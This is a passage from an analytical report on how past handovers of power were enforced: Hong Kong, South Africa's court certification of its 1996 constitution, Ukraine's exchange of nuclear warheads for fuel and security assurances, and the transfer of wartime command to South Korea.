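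Britain suspended its extradition treaty with Hong Kong and extended its arms embargo on China to the territory. Its largest measure was a visa route for residents with British National (Overseas) status and their families, which opened in January 2021. They can work in Britain and apply to settle after five years. By early 2025 Britain had granted more than 200,000 of these visas and about 160,000 people had arrived, roughly 2 per cent of Hong Kong's population. The city lost teachers, nurses and families with children. These departures mostly hurt Hong Kong rather than the central government, and they probably removed many people who might have opposed Beijing. China stopped recognising the British passports that these residents hold. Britain expanded the route again after Lai's sentence.

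Hong Kong's political changes have not caused a lasting drop in share listings. Companies raised over HK$388 billion through Hong Kong listings in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice the total for the same period of 2025, according to the Hong Kong government in HK01's *港府強烈譴責英國《香港半年報告》 斥污衊抹黑港人權及法治狀況* (2026). The government credits the security law, but listings slumped in 2023 under the same law, when high interest rates and China's property crisis were also driving investors away. It's therefore difficult to say how much business the political changes drove away, but any loss was too small to keep companies from returning to the market.

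Britain had its own reasons to limit the penalties. In its March 2026 report, the UK Foreign Office condemned Lai's prosecution and promised continued support for British businesses in Hong Kong. The prime minister had raised the case with Xi on a visit to Beijing in January.

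## South Africa's court review of the new majority's constitution

South Africa's negotiators faced a shift in power similar to Hong Kong's, but inside one country. They set up a court to judge whether the stronger side had kept to the agreement, whereas Hong Kong's treaty named no independent adjudicator.

Between 1990 and 1993 the National Party government negotiated the end of white minority rule with the African National Congress (ANC), the largest liberation movement. Any free election would give the ANC control of Parliament. Under the old system Parliament was supreme, so a new majority could repeal by ordinary vote whatever the two sides had agreed. The government therefore wanted to settle the constitution before it gave up power. The ANC answered that only elected representatives could legitimately write one, and none of the negotiators had won a free election. The talks almost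 failed over this disagreement, according to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Certification of the Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996).

### Two stages with a court between them

In November 1993 the negotiators agreed on a two-stage transition. An interim constitution, which they wrote themselves, would take effect with the election of April 1994. The two houses of the new Parliament would then sit together as a Constitutional Assembly, with two years to adopt a final text by a two-thirds majority. That text had to comply with 34 principles fixed in advance, and it would have no force until a new Constitutional Court certified that every provision complied. The interim constitution of the Republic of South Africa (1993) called the principles "a solemn pact", and its section 74 barred Parliament from amending them or dropping the certification requirement.

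The outgoing government was the holder, the elected Parliament was the recipient, and the ANC was the rising party. The court was the certifier. Country A's engineers had to report before control passed, but the ANC was already in office when the court began its work, and only the power to write permanent rules still depended on the court.

Many of the principles suited the ANC. They required one sovereign state, equality between races and sexes, and a legal system that allowed measures to help disadvantaged groups. Others reassured the minority:

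- courts had to be able to enforce fundamental rights against the government;
- elections had to be broadly proportional, and minority parties had to have a part in making laws;
- amendments to the constitution had to need special procedures and special majorities;
- the powers of the provinces could not be substantially less than under the interim constitution;
- employers had to keep the right to bargain collectively.

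### Shared government until 1999

Two of the principles had an end date. The final constitution had to keep the interim form of national government until 30 April 1999, and it could not allow an earlier national election unless Parliament passed a vote of no confidence in the cabinet.

Joe Slovo, the chairman of the South African Communist Party and an ANC negotiator, contributed much to the idea of temporary guarantees. In 1992 he proposed "sunset" clauses that would provide for power-sharing for a fixed number of years and offer security to the old state's officials. He reasoned that the ANC had not defeated the government, whose soldiers and civil servants could still wreck a new democracy.

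Under the interim constitution, any party with 80 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could name a deputy president, and any party with 20 could claim a proportionate share of cabinet posts. The National Party won 82 seats, so F. W. de Klerk, the outgoing president, became a deputy president under Nelson Mandela. The cabinet was supposed to seek consensus, but the National Party had no veto. Existing civil servants kept their jobs, subject to the law, and the interim constitution protected their pensions.

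The National Party gave up its cabinet seats early, at the end of June 1996. It had voted for the final text in May and announced the next day that it would leave the government. One of its complaints was that the text provided for no power-sharing after 1999. The ANC kept its promise of cabinet seats for as long as the National Party wanted them, so the case only partly tests whether the guarantee could bind the ANC.

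### The court says no

The ANC won just under 63 per cent of the vote in April 1994. This gave it 312 of the 490 seats in the Constitutional Assembly, 15 short of the two-thirds majority needed to pass a text there, so it needed support from other parties. If the assembly deadlocked, the interim constitution eventually allowed a simple majority to put a text to a referendum, where it would need 60 per cent of the vote, less than the ANC had just won. The court also had to certify any text adopted by referendum, and this was the only safeguard that the ANC could not hope to overcome by winning votes.

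The assembly adopted its text on 8 May 1996 with the support of about 86 per cent of its members. The court heard nine days of argument in July. Five political parties and 84 private bodies and individuals had filed objections, and the court also committed to checking provisions that nobody had challenged. It stressed that it had no mandate to judge the wisdom of the assembly's political choices.

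On 6 September, the Constitutional Court of South Africa refused to certify the text. Its second judgment, *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996), lists all the grounds for refusal and examines the assembly's response.

| What the court found wrong in September | What the assembly changed by October |
|---|---|
| Individual employers had no right to bargain collectively | It added the right |
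| The text shielded two statutes, on labour relations and on the truth commission, from constitutional review | It removed both shields |
| Amending the constitution took a larger majority but no special procedure | It required a separate bill, public notice and at least 30 days before a vote |
| The Bill of Rights had no more protection than ordinary clauses | It required the consent of six of the nine provinces as well as two-thirds of the National Assembly |
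| A simple majority could remove the Public Protector, who investigates official misconduct, and the Auditor-General | It required two-thirds |
| The text did not say what the Public Service Commission could do | It listed the commission's powers and gave the provinces nine of its 14 members |
| Local government lacked a proper framework, taxing powers and legislative procedures | It supplied them |
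| The provinces had substantially less power than before | It restored part of that power |

The ground concerning the provinces was the hardest to decide. The National Party and the mainly Zulu Inkatha Freedom Party hoped to govern provinces where they had strong support, while the ANC preferred a stronger national government. The principle did not define a "substantial" loss of power, so the court compared the two constitutions power by power and weighed the differences, a judgment it admitted was partly subjective. Provinces had lost authority over police, tertiary education, local government and traditional leaders. The court found these losses substantial only when combined with clauses that made it easier for national laws to override provincial ones, including a presumption that certain national laws were necessary.

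The assembly had three months to respond and took five weeks. It removed the presumption, tightened the test for overriding provincial laws and gave provinces more say over their police commissioners. It left the provisions on tertiary education, local government and traditional leaders much as they were. On 4 December the court certified the amended text. It held that the provinces still had less power than under the interim constitution, but no longer substantially less. Because the test ruled out only a substantial reduction, the ANC could obey the ruling and still keep a good part of what it wanted.

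The Democratic Party and Inkatha objected to certification in this second round. The National Party, which had objected in the first, formally told the court that it would not object again. The constitution came into force on 4 February 1997.

### Why the ANC obeyed

Obeying the court required little sacrifice from the ANC. The Constitutional Court of South Africa observed in September that the defects, though important, should not be a great obstacle to producing a text that complied. The ANC had also published its own proposals for a bill of rights well before the settlement. Many of its leaders had gone to prison or into exile under a Parliament that no court could restrain, so they had their own reasons to want a Parliament that courts could restrain. The National Party had dropped its most demanding aim, a lasting share of power, before the negotiators finished the principles. If the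 principles had included a permanent minority veto, an order to restore it would have tested the ANC far more severely.

The ANC would also have gained little by defying the court, because a rejected text had no legal force. The interim constitution, which gave the provinces more power, would have stayed in place. To impose its text anyway, the ANC would have had to overthrow the document that gave its own Parliament authority. Delay therefore hurt the party that had grown stronger, whereas under Intelsat's interim agreement Comsat kept its majority for as long as the members failed to agree on new terms.

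The court had credibility with both sides, and its members came from more than one camp. A Judicial Service Commission took part in most of the appointments, and some of the judges had served on the bench under the old government. Arthur Chaskalson, the court's president, had helped defend Mandela at his trial in the 1960s. In September 1995 the court ruled against Mandela in a case brought by the Western Cape, which the National Party governed, and struck down his proclamations changing a law on local elections. Mandela publicly accepted the ruling. A year later, on the same day that it turned down the national text, the court rejected a provincial constitution from KwaZulu-Natal, Inkatha's stronghold, so each side had by then seen it rule against the other.

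A promise to Inkatha suggests what might have happened without a court. Inkatha planned to boycott the 1994 election. About a week before the vote, Mandela and de Klerk agreed with its leader that international mediators would take up the remaining constitutional disputes soon after the election, and Inkatha joined the ballot. The mediation never took place. Inkatha walked out of the Constitutional Assembly in 1995, and the assembly finished the constitution without it. Nobody had the authority to rule that the mediation was due, and the ANC no longer needed Inkatha's participation. The comparison is imperfect because Inkatha wanted far more provincial autonomy than the ANC was willing to give, so keeping this promise might have required the ANC to concede more.

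The white minority's remaining strength probably did more to shape the terms of 1993 than to make the ANC obey the court in 1996. During the talks, white officers commanded the army, and Constand Viljoen, a retired chief of the defence force, was organising Afrikaners who wanted their own state. He took his followers into the election only after the negotiators added a principle on self-determination. By September 1996 the ANC had governed for more than two years and the National Party had left the cabinet, but the ANC still complied. Economic pressure lasted longer. White South Africans still owned most large businesses and could move money abroad, the government wanted foreign investment, and the rand fell sharply during 1996. Ignoring the country's highest court would have alarmed investors, but I know of no decision in which this fear can be separated from the ANC's other reasons.

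The process was also short. Thirty-one months passed between the election and certification, so nobody had to rely on the ANC's restraint for decades, the way Hong Kong's residents had to rely on China's. The ANC's number of seats barely changed in those months. The largest shift in power happened in April 1994, when everyone expected it, and the negotiators had designed the procedure around it.

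### What the principles no longer protected

Certification by the Constitutional Court of South Africa was final, so no court could later reconsider whether the constitution complied with the principles. The judges noted that they could not correct even an obvious mistake of their own. The principles also do not bind later amendments. They now serve mainly as a guide to interpreting the constitution, because the Court asked future judges to keep to the readings on which it had based its approval.

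From then on the minority depended on the ordinary courts and the rules for amendment. Parliament can change most clauses with a two-thirds vote of the National Assembly. Amending the Bill of Rights also requires the support of six provinces, and changing the constitution's founding values requires 75 per cent of the Assembly. The Constitution of the Republic of South Africa (1996) lists seventeen amendments by 2012.

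One of these amendments removed a protection that the court had discussed in 1996. The original text made members of Parliament give up their seats if they left their party. The court approved that rule, remarking that without it a governing party might lure members from small parties and gain a special majority that voters had not given it. In 2003 Parliament amended the constitution to let members change parties during set periods. The ANC had won 266 seats in 1999, one short of two-thirds, and defections in 2003 took it to 275. Parliament abolished the practice a few years later.

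The ANC then won almost 70 per cent of the vote in 2004 and led all nine provincial governments. For the next five years it had enough votes to amend the Bill of Rights by itself, but it did not do so. In December 2021, when it had fewer seats, it tried to amend the Bill of Rights to make it easier to take land without compensation. The bill received 204 of the 267 votes it needed.

The principles also did not cover some institutions that later mattered. In 1996, objectors complained that the president would appoint the head of the national prosecuting authority. The court replied that the principles did not prescribe any model for prosecutors, and that courts could review abuses under the text's guarantee of independence. In 2018 the court carried out such a review, holding that President Jacob Zuma had unlawfully removed one head of the authority and setting aside the appointment of the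 next.

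## Ukraine's exchange of warheads for fuel and assurances

South Africa's court could refuse a text because the new majority needed its approval. Ukraine's only comparable leverage over Russia was the nuclear warheads that the Soviet Union had left in Ukraine, and in 1994 Ukraine agreed to give them up. Russia compensated Ukraine in instalments as the warheads left. It also promised, with no end date, to respect Ukraine's borders, but it broke that promise in 2014, nearly eighteen years after the last warhead had gone.

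### What Ukraine held after 1991

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had combined. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011), a history by an American diplomat who took part in the talks, lists 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers to carry them. Ukraine also had some 2,500 tactical warheads, meant for shorter ranges.

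The tactical warheads left first, and Ukraine received nothing for them at the time. President Leonid Kravchuk halted the transfers in March 1992, saying he had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling the weapons, but they resumed within a month. On 6 May he said about half had gone. The next day he said all of them had, except those of the Black Sea Fleet, which both countries claimed. Either his defence ministry had not kept him informed or Russia had removed the weapons without telling Ukrainian officials. After this, Ukraine insisted on a say over the strategic warheads.

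Ukrainian soldiers guarded the strategic warheads in storage, though American officials assumed that Russians did until a casual conversation in the autumn of 1993. The nuclear scholar Mariana Budjeryn wrote in *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) that Moscow had kept control of the three central storage sites. She corrected this in *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a forum on her book, citing a former missile commander who wrote that the sites had joined Ukraine's armed forces in 1992. But Russia had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads, so Ukraine could not have used them as they were.

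Only the Russian president had the key and code needed to authorise a launch. Kravchuk wanted a device that could block a launch, but it proved technically infeasible. Instead, he shared a spoken code with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine and was not supposed to carry out an order from Moscow without it. Kravchuk's veto therefore depended on Mikhtyuk's loyalty, and he could not launch a missile himself.

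Russian officials claimed Ukraine was trying to gain independent launch control. American officials thought it might have the technical ability to do so, but that Moscow was overstating the danger. Ukraine never made a serious attempt, so whether it could have succeeded remains unknown.

Launch control alone would not have given Ukraine a lasting deterrent. Soon after independence, officers of the missile army met officials in Kyiv to consider what keeping a nuclear force would require. The warheads had a service life of 10 to 15 years at most, and many would expire before 2000. Ukraine had no test site and could neither enrich uranium nor extract plutonium from spent fuel. It built the SS-24 missile itself but depended on Russia to maintain the older SS-19. Building a full nuclear infrastructure would have cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. The government did not publicise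 this review, perhaps, Pifer suggests, because doing so would have weakened its bargaining position.

Ukraine was therefore bargaining with an asset that lost value every year. But as long as Ukrainian soldiers guarded the warheads, Russia could not collect them without Ukraine's cooperation.

### Why Kyiv asked for a price

In 1990, while still a Soviet republic, Ukraine declared that it would have no nuclear weapons. The 1986 Chornobyl reactor disaster had turned many people against anything nuclear. *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (Blair, 1993) traces the first doubts about this pledge to the failed coup of August 1991, when the plotters in Moscow sent a general to Kyiv to demand obedience under threat of invasion. Russia's parliament gave Ukraine another reason to hesitate in July 1993, when it voted unanimously that the Crimean port of Sevastopol was Russian.

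Many Ukrainian officials and legislators began to claim that Ukraine owned the warheads. Sinovets and Budjeryn's *Interpreting the Bomb* reports that American leaders took this as a sign that Ukraine wanted a deterrent. It was also a claim to payment, since the uranium in the warheads could be diluted into reactor fuel. Deseret News reported in 1994 that sales of this uranium might earn Ukraine $1 billion.

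Kravchuk and Russian President Boris Yeltsin announced a deal in September 1993, but it collapsed almost at once. In November Ukraine's parliament approved the treaty on reducing strategic arms with so many conditions that Washington and Moscow refused to accept the vote. One condition would have required Ukraine to eliminate only 42 per cent of the warheads. By then the United States had joined the talks as a third party and offered money.

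### Fuel for warheads, shipment by shipment

Kravchuk, Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton signed the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) in Moscow. It provided for "simultaneous actions", in which Ukraine would send warheads to Russia while Russia sent back reactor fuel. Within ten months Russia had to supply fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine had to send at least 200 warheads. Ukrainian observers would watch Russia dismantle them. The United States promised Ukraine at least $175 million for disarmament. It also advanced Russia $60 million, because the Russian atomic ministry could not afford to start making the fuel.

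The presidents put two further promises in private letters. Kravchuk committed Ukraine to transferring every warhead by 1 June 1996, a date he wanted to keep from critics at home. Yeltsin promised compensation for the tactical warheads that Russia had taken in 1992, a promise he did not want other former Soviet republics to hear about. In February the two governments agreed to write off between $400 million and $520 million of Ukraine's debt. Russia had refused the previous summer to provide fuel in return for those warheads. Because Ukraine still held other weapons that Russia wanted, it obtained payment for the ones it had already lost.

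Neither country had to complete its part first, whereas in the atomic talks of 1946 each side had asked the other to do so. Ukraine sent the first 60 warheads in March 1994. If Russia had kept them and withheld the fuel, it would have gained about 3 per cent of the strategic warheads and risked not getting the rest. Under the keeping condition, the gain from refusing was never more than a shipment or two, and the loss was everything still to be exchanged.

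The exchange worked despite some delays and a late dispute. Ukraine complained at first that the fuel was slow to arrive, but it began receiving deliveries by April, and later delays were short. The sharpest dispute came in May 1996, when a disagreement over the debt write-off threatened to stop the final transfers. Trouble could be expected at that point because each side was about to lose its means of making the other comply. The two sides settled the dispute, and the last two trains carrying warheads left Ukraine on 31 May.

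Belarus and Kazakhstan also had Soviet warheads and agreed to give them up with much less argument, so the instalments alone do not explain why Ukraine's exchange succeeded. Russia badly wanted to be the only nuclear state among the former republics, and the United States was willing to pay for this. The instalments ensured that Russia could not get the warheads without compensating Ukraine.

### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

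Ukraine received the security assurances on 5 December 1994, when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. That day in Budapest, it signed the six-paragraph *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994) with Russia, the United States and Britain. The three powers reaffirmed their commitment to "respect the independence and sovereignty and the existing borders of Ukraine" and to "refrain from the threat or use of force" against it. They also promised not to use economic coercion against Ukraine, or nuclear weapons except in narrow circumstances. All four countries agreed to "consult" if a question arose about these commitments.

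The Americans used "assurance" to mean a state's promise about its own conduct, as distinct from a guarantee, which commits a state to act if someone else attacks, as the United States has promised its NATO allies. Under the memorandum, Russia promised not to invade Ukraine, but neither the United States nor Britain promised to defend it. Their only promise of help was to seek action by the United Nations Security Council, where Russia had a veto, if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons.

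American officials had chosen the word "assurances" carefully. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker agreed to offer assurances only if they repeated what the United States had already promised to others. Ukraine proposed a treaty on security guarantees in July 1993, and the Americans refused. Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for "assurance" and "guarantee", so the memorandum's titles in those languages read as "guarantees". Before the three presidents signed the January statement, American diplomats read into the negotiating record that the word meant "assurance" wherever it appeared, and the Ukrainian and Russian delegations confirmed this. Ukraine's negotiators therefore knew they were getting assurances, although Ukrainian voters who read the title might not have.

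| | Trilateral Statement, January 1994 | Budapest Memorandum, December 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| What Ukraine received | Reactor fuel and money for dismantling | Promises about borders, force and economic pressure |
| When Russia had to perform | Month by month until mid-1996 | From signature, with no end date |
| What Ukraine could do if Russia stopped | Stop the trains | Ask for consultations |
| Ukraine's leverage after June 1996 | No longer needed | None from the warheads |

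The United States wanted a political document, partly to avoid a vote in the Senate. Ukraine treated the memorandum as a treaty and registered it with the United Nations in October 2014, after Russia had seized Crimea. A more binding form would probably not have helped, because Russia also broke its existing legal duty under the United Nations Charter not to use force against Ukraine, and the 1997 friendship treaty in which it again promised to respect Ukraine's borders.

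### Russia's conduct in 2014 and 2022

In February 2014, after months of protest, Ukraine's president Viktor Yanukovych fled Kyiv. Russian troops without insignia took control of Crimea, and Russia annexed it in March. Russian forces then helped start and sustain a war in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine. On 24 February 2022, Russia began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Ukraine used the consultation clause in 2014. The American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris on 5 March, but Russia did not take part. The memorandum did not say what would happen if a signatory stayed away. Shortly before the 2022 invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky told a conference in Munich that Ukraine had asked for consultations three times without result and was now asking again. He said that if this request also failed, Ukraine would be entitled to doubt the whole 1994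 bargain.

Russia has offered several justifications, most of which leave the memorandum formally intact. On 4 March 2014 President Vladimir Putin said that if the change of power in Kyiv was a revolution, it had created a new state with which Russia had signed nothing. Under international law, however, a state's treaties remain in force when its government changes, even by revolution. The Russian foreign ministry argued that Russia had never undertaken to force any part of Ukraine's population to remain in the country. That argument might have held if Crimea had left on its own, but Russian soldiers had taken control before Crimeans voted. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov later claimed that Russia's only obligation under the memorandum was not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, although the first three paragraphs clearly contain other obligations.

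In 2022 Putin claimed a right of self-defence, citing requests for help from two separatist republics in the Donbas that Russia had recognised three days earlier. The memorandum makes an exception for self-defence, but Ukraine had not attacked Russia, and Russia had already broken its promise to respect Ukraine's existing borders by recognising the republics.

Neither the United States nor Britain broke its own promise. Both imposed sanctions in 2014, and after the full-scale invasion they sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons, which the memorandum did not require. Polskie Radio, Poland's public broadcaster, nevertheless concluded in 2025 that the other signatories had not done enough to stop Russia. The Western response in 2022 hurt Russia far more than the one in 2014, but nobody had specified it in advance, so it could do little to deter Putin from invading.

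Russia's economy was in collapse when it signed the memorandum. By 2014 Russia had recovered and modernised its army, while Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold. Russia's greater strength helps explain why it could break the promise, but not why it did so in 2014 and not earlier. Yanukovych's fall better explains the timing, because it threatened Moscow's influence in Kyiv and cast doubt on the future of its naval base at Sevastopol.

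### Was disarming a mistake?

Many Ukrainians have concluded that their country should have kept its nuclear weapons. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued for this at the time in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993). He reasoned that Ukraine could not defend itself against a nuclear-armed Russia with conventional weapons and that no state, including the United States, would give it a meaningful guarantee, so only nuclear weapons could reliably deter a Russian attack. The article's abstract adds that war would be much more likely if Ukraine had to rely on a large conventional army, and predicts that Ukraine would keep its nuclear weapons whatever happened.

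The last prediction was wrong, but the fear of Russia and the doubt about guarantees now look well founded. Pifer writes in the 2025 forum that neither American nor Ukrainian officials foresaw what Russia would do, and that Ukraine might well have decided differently if it had seriously expected an invasion.

The main reply is that Ukraine never had a working deterrent. Budjeryn points out that Ukraine would have had to maintain and eventually replace the warheads, and that it lacked the fuel cycle and the money to do so. She says that custody of the warheads gave Ukraine more choice than earlier accounts recognized, but did not much change this calculation. Ukraine's economy was also shrinking fast, and Pifer argues that trying to keep the weapons would have blocked American and European aid, support for International Monetary Fund loans and a partnership with NATO. Budjeryn writes that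 a Ukraine that kept part of the arsenal "would not be the same country it is today but with nuclear weapons".

*The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, published in the same journal as Mearsheimer's article, challenged the claims that nuclear weapons would stabilize the region and provide an ultimate guarantee of Ukraine's security. Ukraine would have needed time to build an independent launch system, and Russia would have had a reason to strike before the system was ready. This is the danger Fearon identified, with Russia as the side about to lose an advantage.

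These arguments show that keeping the bomb would have been expensive and risky in the 1990s, but not that it would have failed to deter Russia in 2022 if Ukraine had managed it. Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack, and Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in 2024 despite Russia's arsenal. But a government planning to capture Kyiv would have had to consider the possible destruction of Moscow. It is hard to weigh that deterrent effect against hypothetical decades of poverty and isolation.

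The regret is easier to defend if it concerns the terms. Ukraine bargained well for what it could receive while the warheads were leaving. It might also have asked for Western weapons or an early demarcation of its border with Russia, which Moscow was slow to begin. It is uncertain whether Washington and Moscow would have agreed, since the United States had refused any new commitment to defend Ukraine and Kyiv had little reason to wait as the warheads aged.

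### What Ukraine asked for in 2025 and 2026

On the memorandum's thirtieth anniversary, in December 2024, Ukraine's foreign ministry called it a monument to short-sightedness and said that only NATO membership would be a real guarantee. Because the United States would not support membership, Ukraine sought promises that would fill each gap in the Budapest text when talks on ending the war intensified in 2025.

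Ukraine wanted the United States and European states to commit in advance to responding to an attack, as in Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all. The Trump administration's November 2025 draft peace plan moved some way towards this. It provided for a coordinated military response and the return of all sanctions if Russia invaded again. In December Zelensky said that Ukraine could give up its aim of joining NATO in exchange for legally binding guarantees. He wanted the US Congress to approve them, a step that the 1994 memorandum was deliberately drafted to avoid.

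Ukraine and its partners also wanted someone to establish quickly who had broken a cease-fire. In 2014 Putin at first denied that the soldiers in Crimea were Russian, and other governments lost time. European leaders who met Zelensky in Berlin in December 2025 supported an American-led system to monitor a cease-fire and attribute violations. That system would be what this report calls a certifier, which the memorandum lacked.

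Other demands would give Ukraine protection that does not depend on a later decision abroad. The American draft of November would have limited Ukraine's army to 600,000 soldiers. Ukraine negotiated for 800,000, and the leaders in Berlin backed that figure. On 6 January 2026, France and Britain signed a declaration with Ukraine in Paris on stationing troops in Ukraine after a cease-fire. Having soldiers already in the country would make it harder for their governments to stay out of a new war. Russia rejected the plan and said it would treat such troops as legitimate targets.

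Russia wanted to be one of the guarantors of Ukraine's security. During talks in Istanbul in 2022, it proposed that the guarantors could act only if all of them agreed, which would have let Russia block help against its own attack. Russian Foreign Minister Lavrov returned to the Istanbul terms in August 2025, and Ukraine refused them.

Zelensky said in late December 2025 that the American offer was for 15 years of guarantees, which the parties could extend, and that he had asked for up to 50. A fixed term might encourage Russia to wait, but the length of a guarantee matters less than whether the guarantor would still be willing to act on it. The memorandum had no end date, and this gave Ukraine no more protection.

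That willingness is the hardest thing to secure, because any guarantor would have to risk war with a nuclear power. In the 2025 forum, Polina Sinovets argues that Russia's nuclear threats kept American troops out of the war in 2022. She quotes President Joe Biden, who said in 2023 that fully ejecting Russia from Ukraine would bring "a very strong likelihood of nuclear use". A future president who signed a guarantee would have the same fear.

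In January 2026 Zelensky said the text of the guarantees with the United States was ready to sign. But press reports that month said Washington first wanted Ukraine to agree to leave the part of the Donetsk region it still held. The White House denied this. That land contains some of Ukraine's strongest defensive lines. If Ukraine withdrew first, it would again be exchanging something it could not easily recover for a promise, this time with Russian troops already on its territory.

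## The transfer of wartime command to South Korea

Ukraine lost its leverage when it gave up its warheads, but South Korea has grown much stronger while waiting for the United States to carry out a transfer. If war broke out on the Korean peninsula, an American general would command the combined forces of both countries. In 2007 the two governments agreed that South Korea would take wartime control of its own forces in 2012. Nineteen years after that agreement, an American is still in command, and the allies disagree about whether the conditions for replacing him have changed.

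### What the American general controls

Operational control, which is narrower than full command, is the authority to assign tasks to forces that a government has already placed under a commander. An American four-star general heads the Combined Forces Command, which the allies set up in 1978, and a South Korean four-star general is his deputy. The commander, currently General Xavier Brunson, takes direction from the defence ministers and joint chiefs of both countries. The researcher Clint Work explains in KEI's *Can Seoul Take the Lead & The Alliance Expand Its Aperture?* that the commander cannot change the mission of South Korean troops or send them outside an agreed area, and that each president remains commander-in-chief of his own forces.

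Under the current plan, the two generals would swap posts. The consultations between governments would continue, but the South Korean general would direct the fighting, and the American troops assigned to the command would serve under him. Members of Congress have expressed reservations about this for years.

Washington would also lose some influence over a war. Work describes an American "control rod" logic, named after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor. An American commander can help restrain South Korea from retaliating too heavily against the North, and steer a conflict towards an outcome that suits the United States. As the current holder of command, the United States therefore has something to lose from the transfer, even though the organisation would look much the same afterwards.

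### How a fixed date became a set of conditions

On 14 July 1950, less than three weeks after North Korea's invasion began the Korean War, South Korean President Syngman Rhee wrote to General Douglas MacArthur, who led the United Nations forces. He handed over "command authority" over all South Korean troops "as long as the current hostile situation lasts", according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US aim to meet OPCON transfer conditions by Q1 2029*. The armistice of 1953 stopped the fighting, but no peace treaty followed. A later agreement reduced command authority to operational control, and in 1994 South Korea regained peacetime control of its forces.

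The 2007 agreement set the wartime transfer for 17 April 2012. It would have dissolved the Combined Forces Command and put a South Korean command in the lead, with a separate American command in support. After North Korea torpedoed a South Korean warship in 2010, the allies postponed the transfer to 1 December 2015. In October 2014 they dropped the date.

Intelsat took over its management from Comsat by the agreed deadline, but most of its members wanted the takeover. In Korea, both governments wanted to postpone the transfer, so a fixed date did not protect South Koreans who still wanted it.

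South Korea itself proposed the 2014 change, which the Pentagon's *Joint Communiqué The 46th ROK-U.S. Security Consultative Meeting* (2014) calls the "ROK-proposed conditions-based approach" (ROK stands for Republic of Korea). The South Korean defence minister had already raised the idea in 2013, citing the North's growing nuclear and missile threat. His successor, Han Min-koo, gave similar reasons in 2014 and aimed to have a range of new capabilities ready by 2020, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US, South Korea Announce Wartime Control Agreement*. Open-ended conditions suited Han's government, which worried about taking command too early, much better than they suit a later government that wants command quickly.

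### Three conditions and three stages of testing

In November 2015 the two defence ministers signed the Conditions-based Operational Control Transition Plan. It sets three conditions:

- South Korea has the military capabilities to lead the combined defence;
- the alliance can counter North Korea's nuclear and missile threats;
- the security environment on the peninsula and in the region is suitable for a stable transfer.

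Work considers the first two conditions clear and concrete but the third open to interpretation. The third also depends partly on what North Korea, China and Russia do, so South Korea could buy every weapon on its list and still not meet the condition.

Alongside the conditions, the allies test in three stages whether a future command under a South Korean general could do its job. The Stimson Center's *Redefining the US–ROK Alliance in an Era of Uncertainty* (2026) describes the stages, and VOA's Korean service reported on the allies' progress on 1 December 2026.

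| Stage | What the allies test | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial operational capability | Whether the future command has the basic ability to operate | Completed in 2019 |
| Full operational capability | Whether it meets agreed standards in command and control, intelligence and surveillance, firepower and supply | Assessment finished in the 2026 summer exercise, but no certification announced |
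| Full mission capability | Whether it can carry out its full wartime mission | Still to come |

The two governments certify the command themselves. Their militaries use exercises to judge whether it meets standards they set together, and the two defence ministers then decide whether to certify the result, normally at their annual Security Consultative Meeting. After the last stage, the presidents set the date of the transfer on the ministers' recommendation. If the two sides disagree, neither can outvote the other or appeal to an arbitrator. Unlike the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, the arrangement has no outside panel to decide whether the conditions have been met.

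Each government therefore has a veto at every stage, but the effect is unequal because the American general stays in command unless both agree to a transfer. South Korea can block a transfer that it considers premature, as its governments might have wished to do in 2010 or 2014, but it cannot use its veto to obtain one. A refusal in Korea leaves command with its current holder, whereas the Constitutional Court's refusal in South Africa put pressure on the rising party.

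Passing a test does not guarantee certification. In 2022 the ministers recorded that the future command had met the criteria on every task in the second stage. They then agreed to finish evaluating the capabilities and systems under the first two conditions "before discussing" certification of full operational capability, according to the Pentagon's *54th Security Consultative Meeting Joint Communique* (2022).

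A South Korean critic could say that the allies added a requirement after the command had passed its test. Work's more favourable view is that officials had learned from years of friction and were aligning the tests with South Korea's equipment purchases, so that a headquarters would not be certified without the means to fight. South Korea also agreed to the change. President Yoon Suk Yeol's government put less emphasis on taking the lead and more on strengthening the American promise to defend the South, including with nuclear weapons. Washington is therefore not solely to blame for the delay after 2022.

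### The dispute of 2026

Yoon's successor, Lee Jae Myung, made the transfer a priority and aimed to complete it by 2028. In November 2025 the ministers agreed to draw up a roadmap to "expedite" the conditions and to pursue certification of the second stage in 2026, according to the Pentagon's *57th Security Consultative Meeting Joint Communique* (2025). In April 2026 Brunson told a congressional committee that under the roadmap the allies would meet the conditions by the second quarter of the American fiscal year 2029 (January to March 2029).

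The two targets were close, but Brunson's was for meeting the conditions, and the presidents would still have to approve the transfer afterwards. President Donald Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, during Brunson's target quarter, so a new American president might make the final decision.

On 14 October 2026 Brunson told a conference in Washington that conditions had changed and "we have new standards which we have to uphold". He cited missiles that North Korea had launched that week as evidence. He said he supported the transfer but warned against letting a timetable override military requirements. The South Korean defence ministry replied the next day that the agreed conditions still applied, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul sticks to existing agreement on OPCON transfer*. Its spokesperson, Chung Binna, added as her personal opinion that the transfer would never happen if the requirements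 for it kept changing.

The allies also disagreed about results they had already recorded. American officials had reportedly asked whether some requirements that the allies judged satisfied in 2025 still met current needs, while South Korea preferred to let those assessments stand. This dispute matters more than the wording of the conditions because, if the allies can reopen an item after South Korea has passed it, South Korea cannot be sure that further spending will bring the transfer closer.

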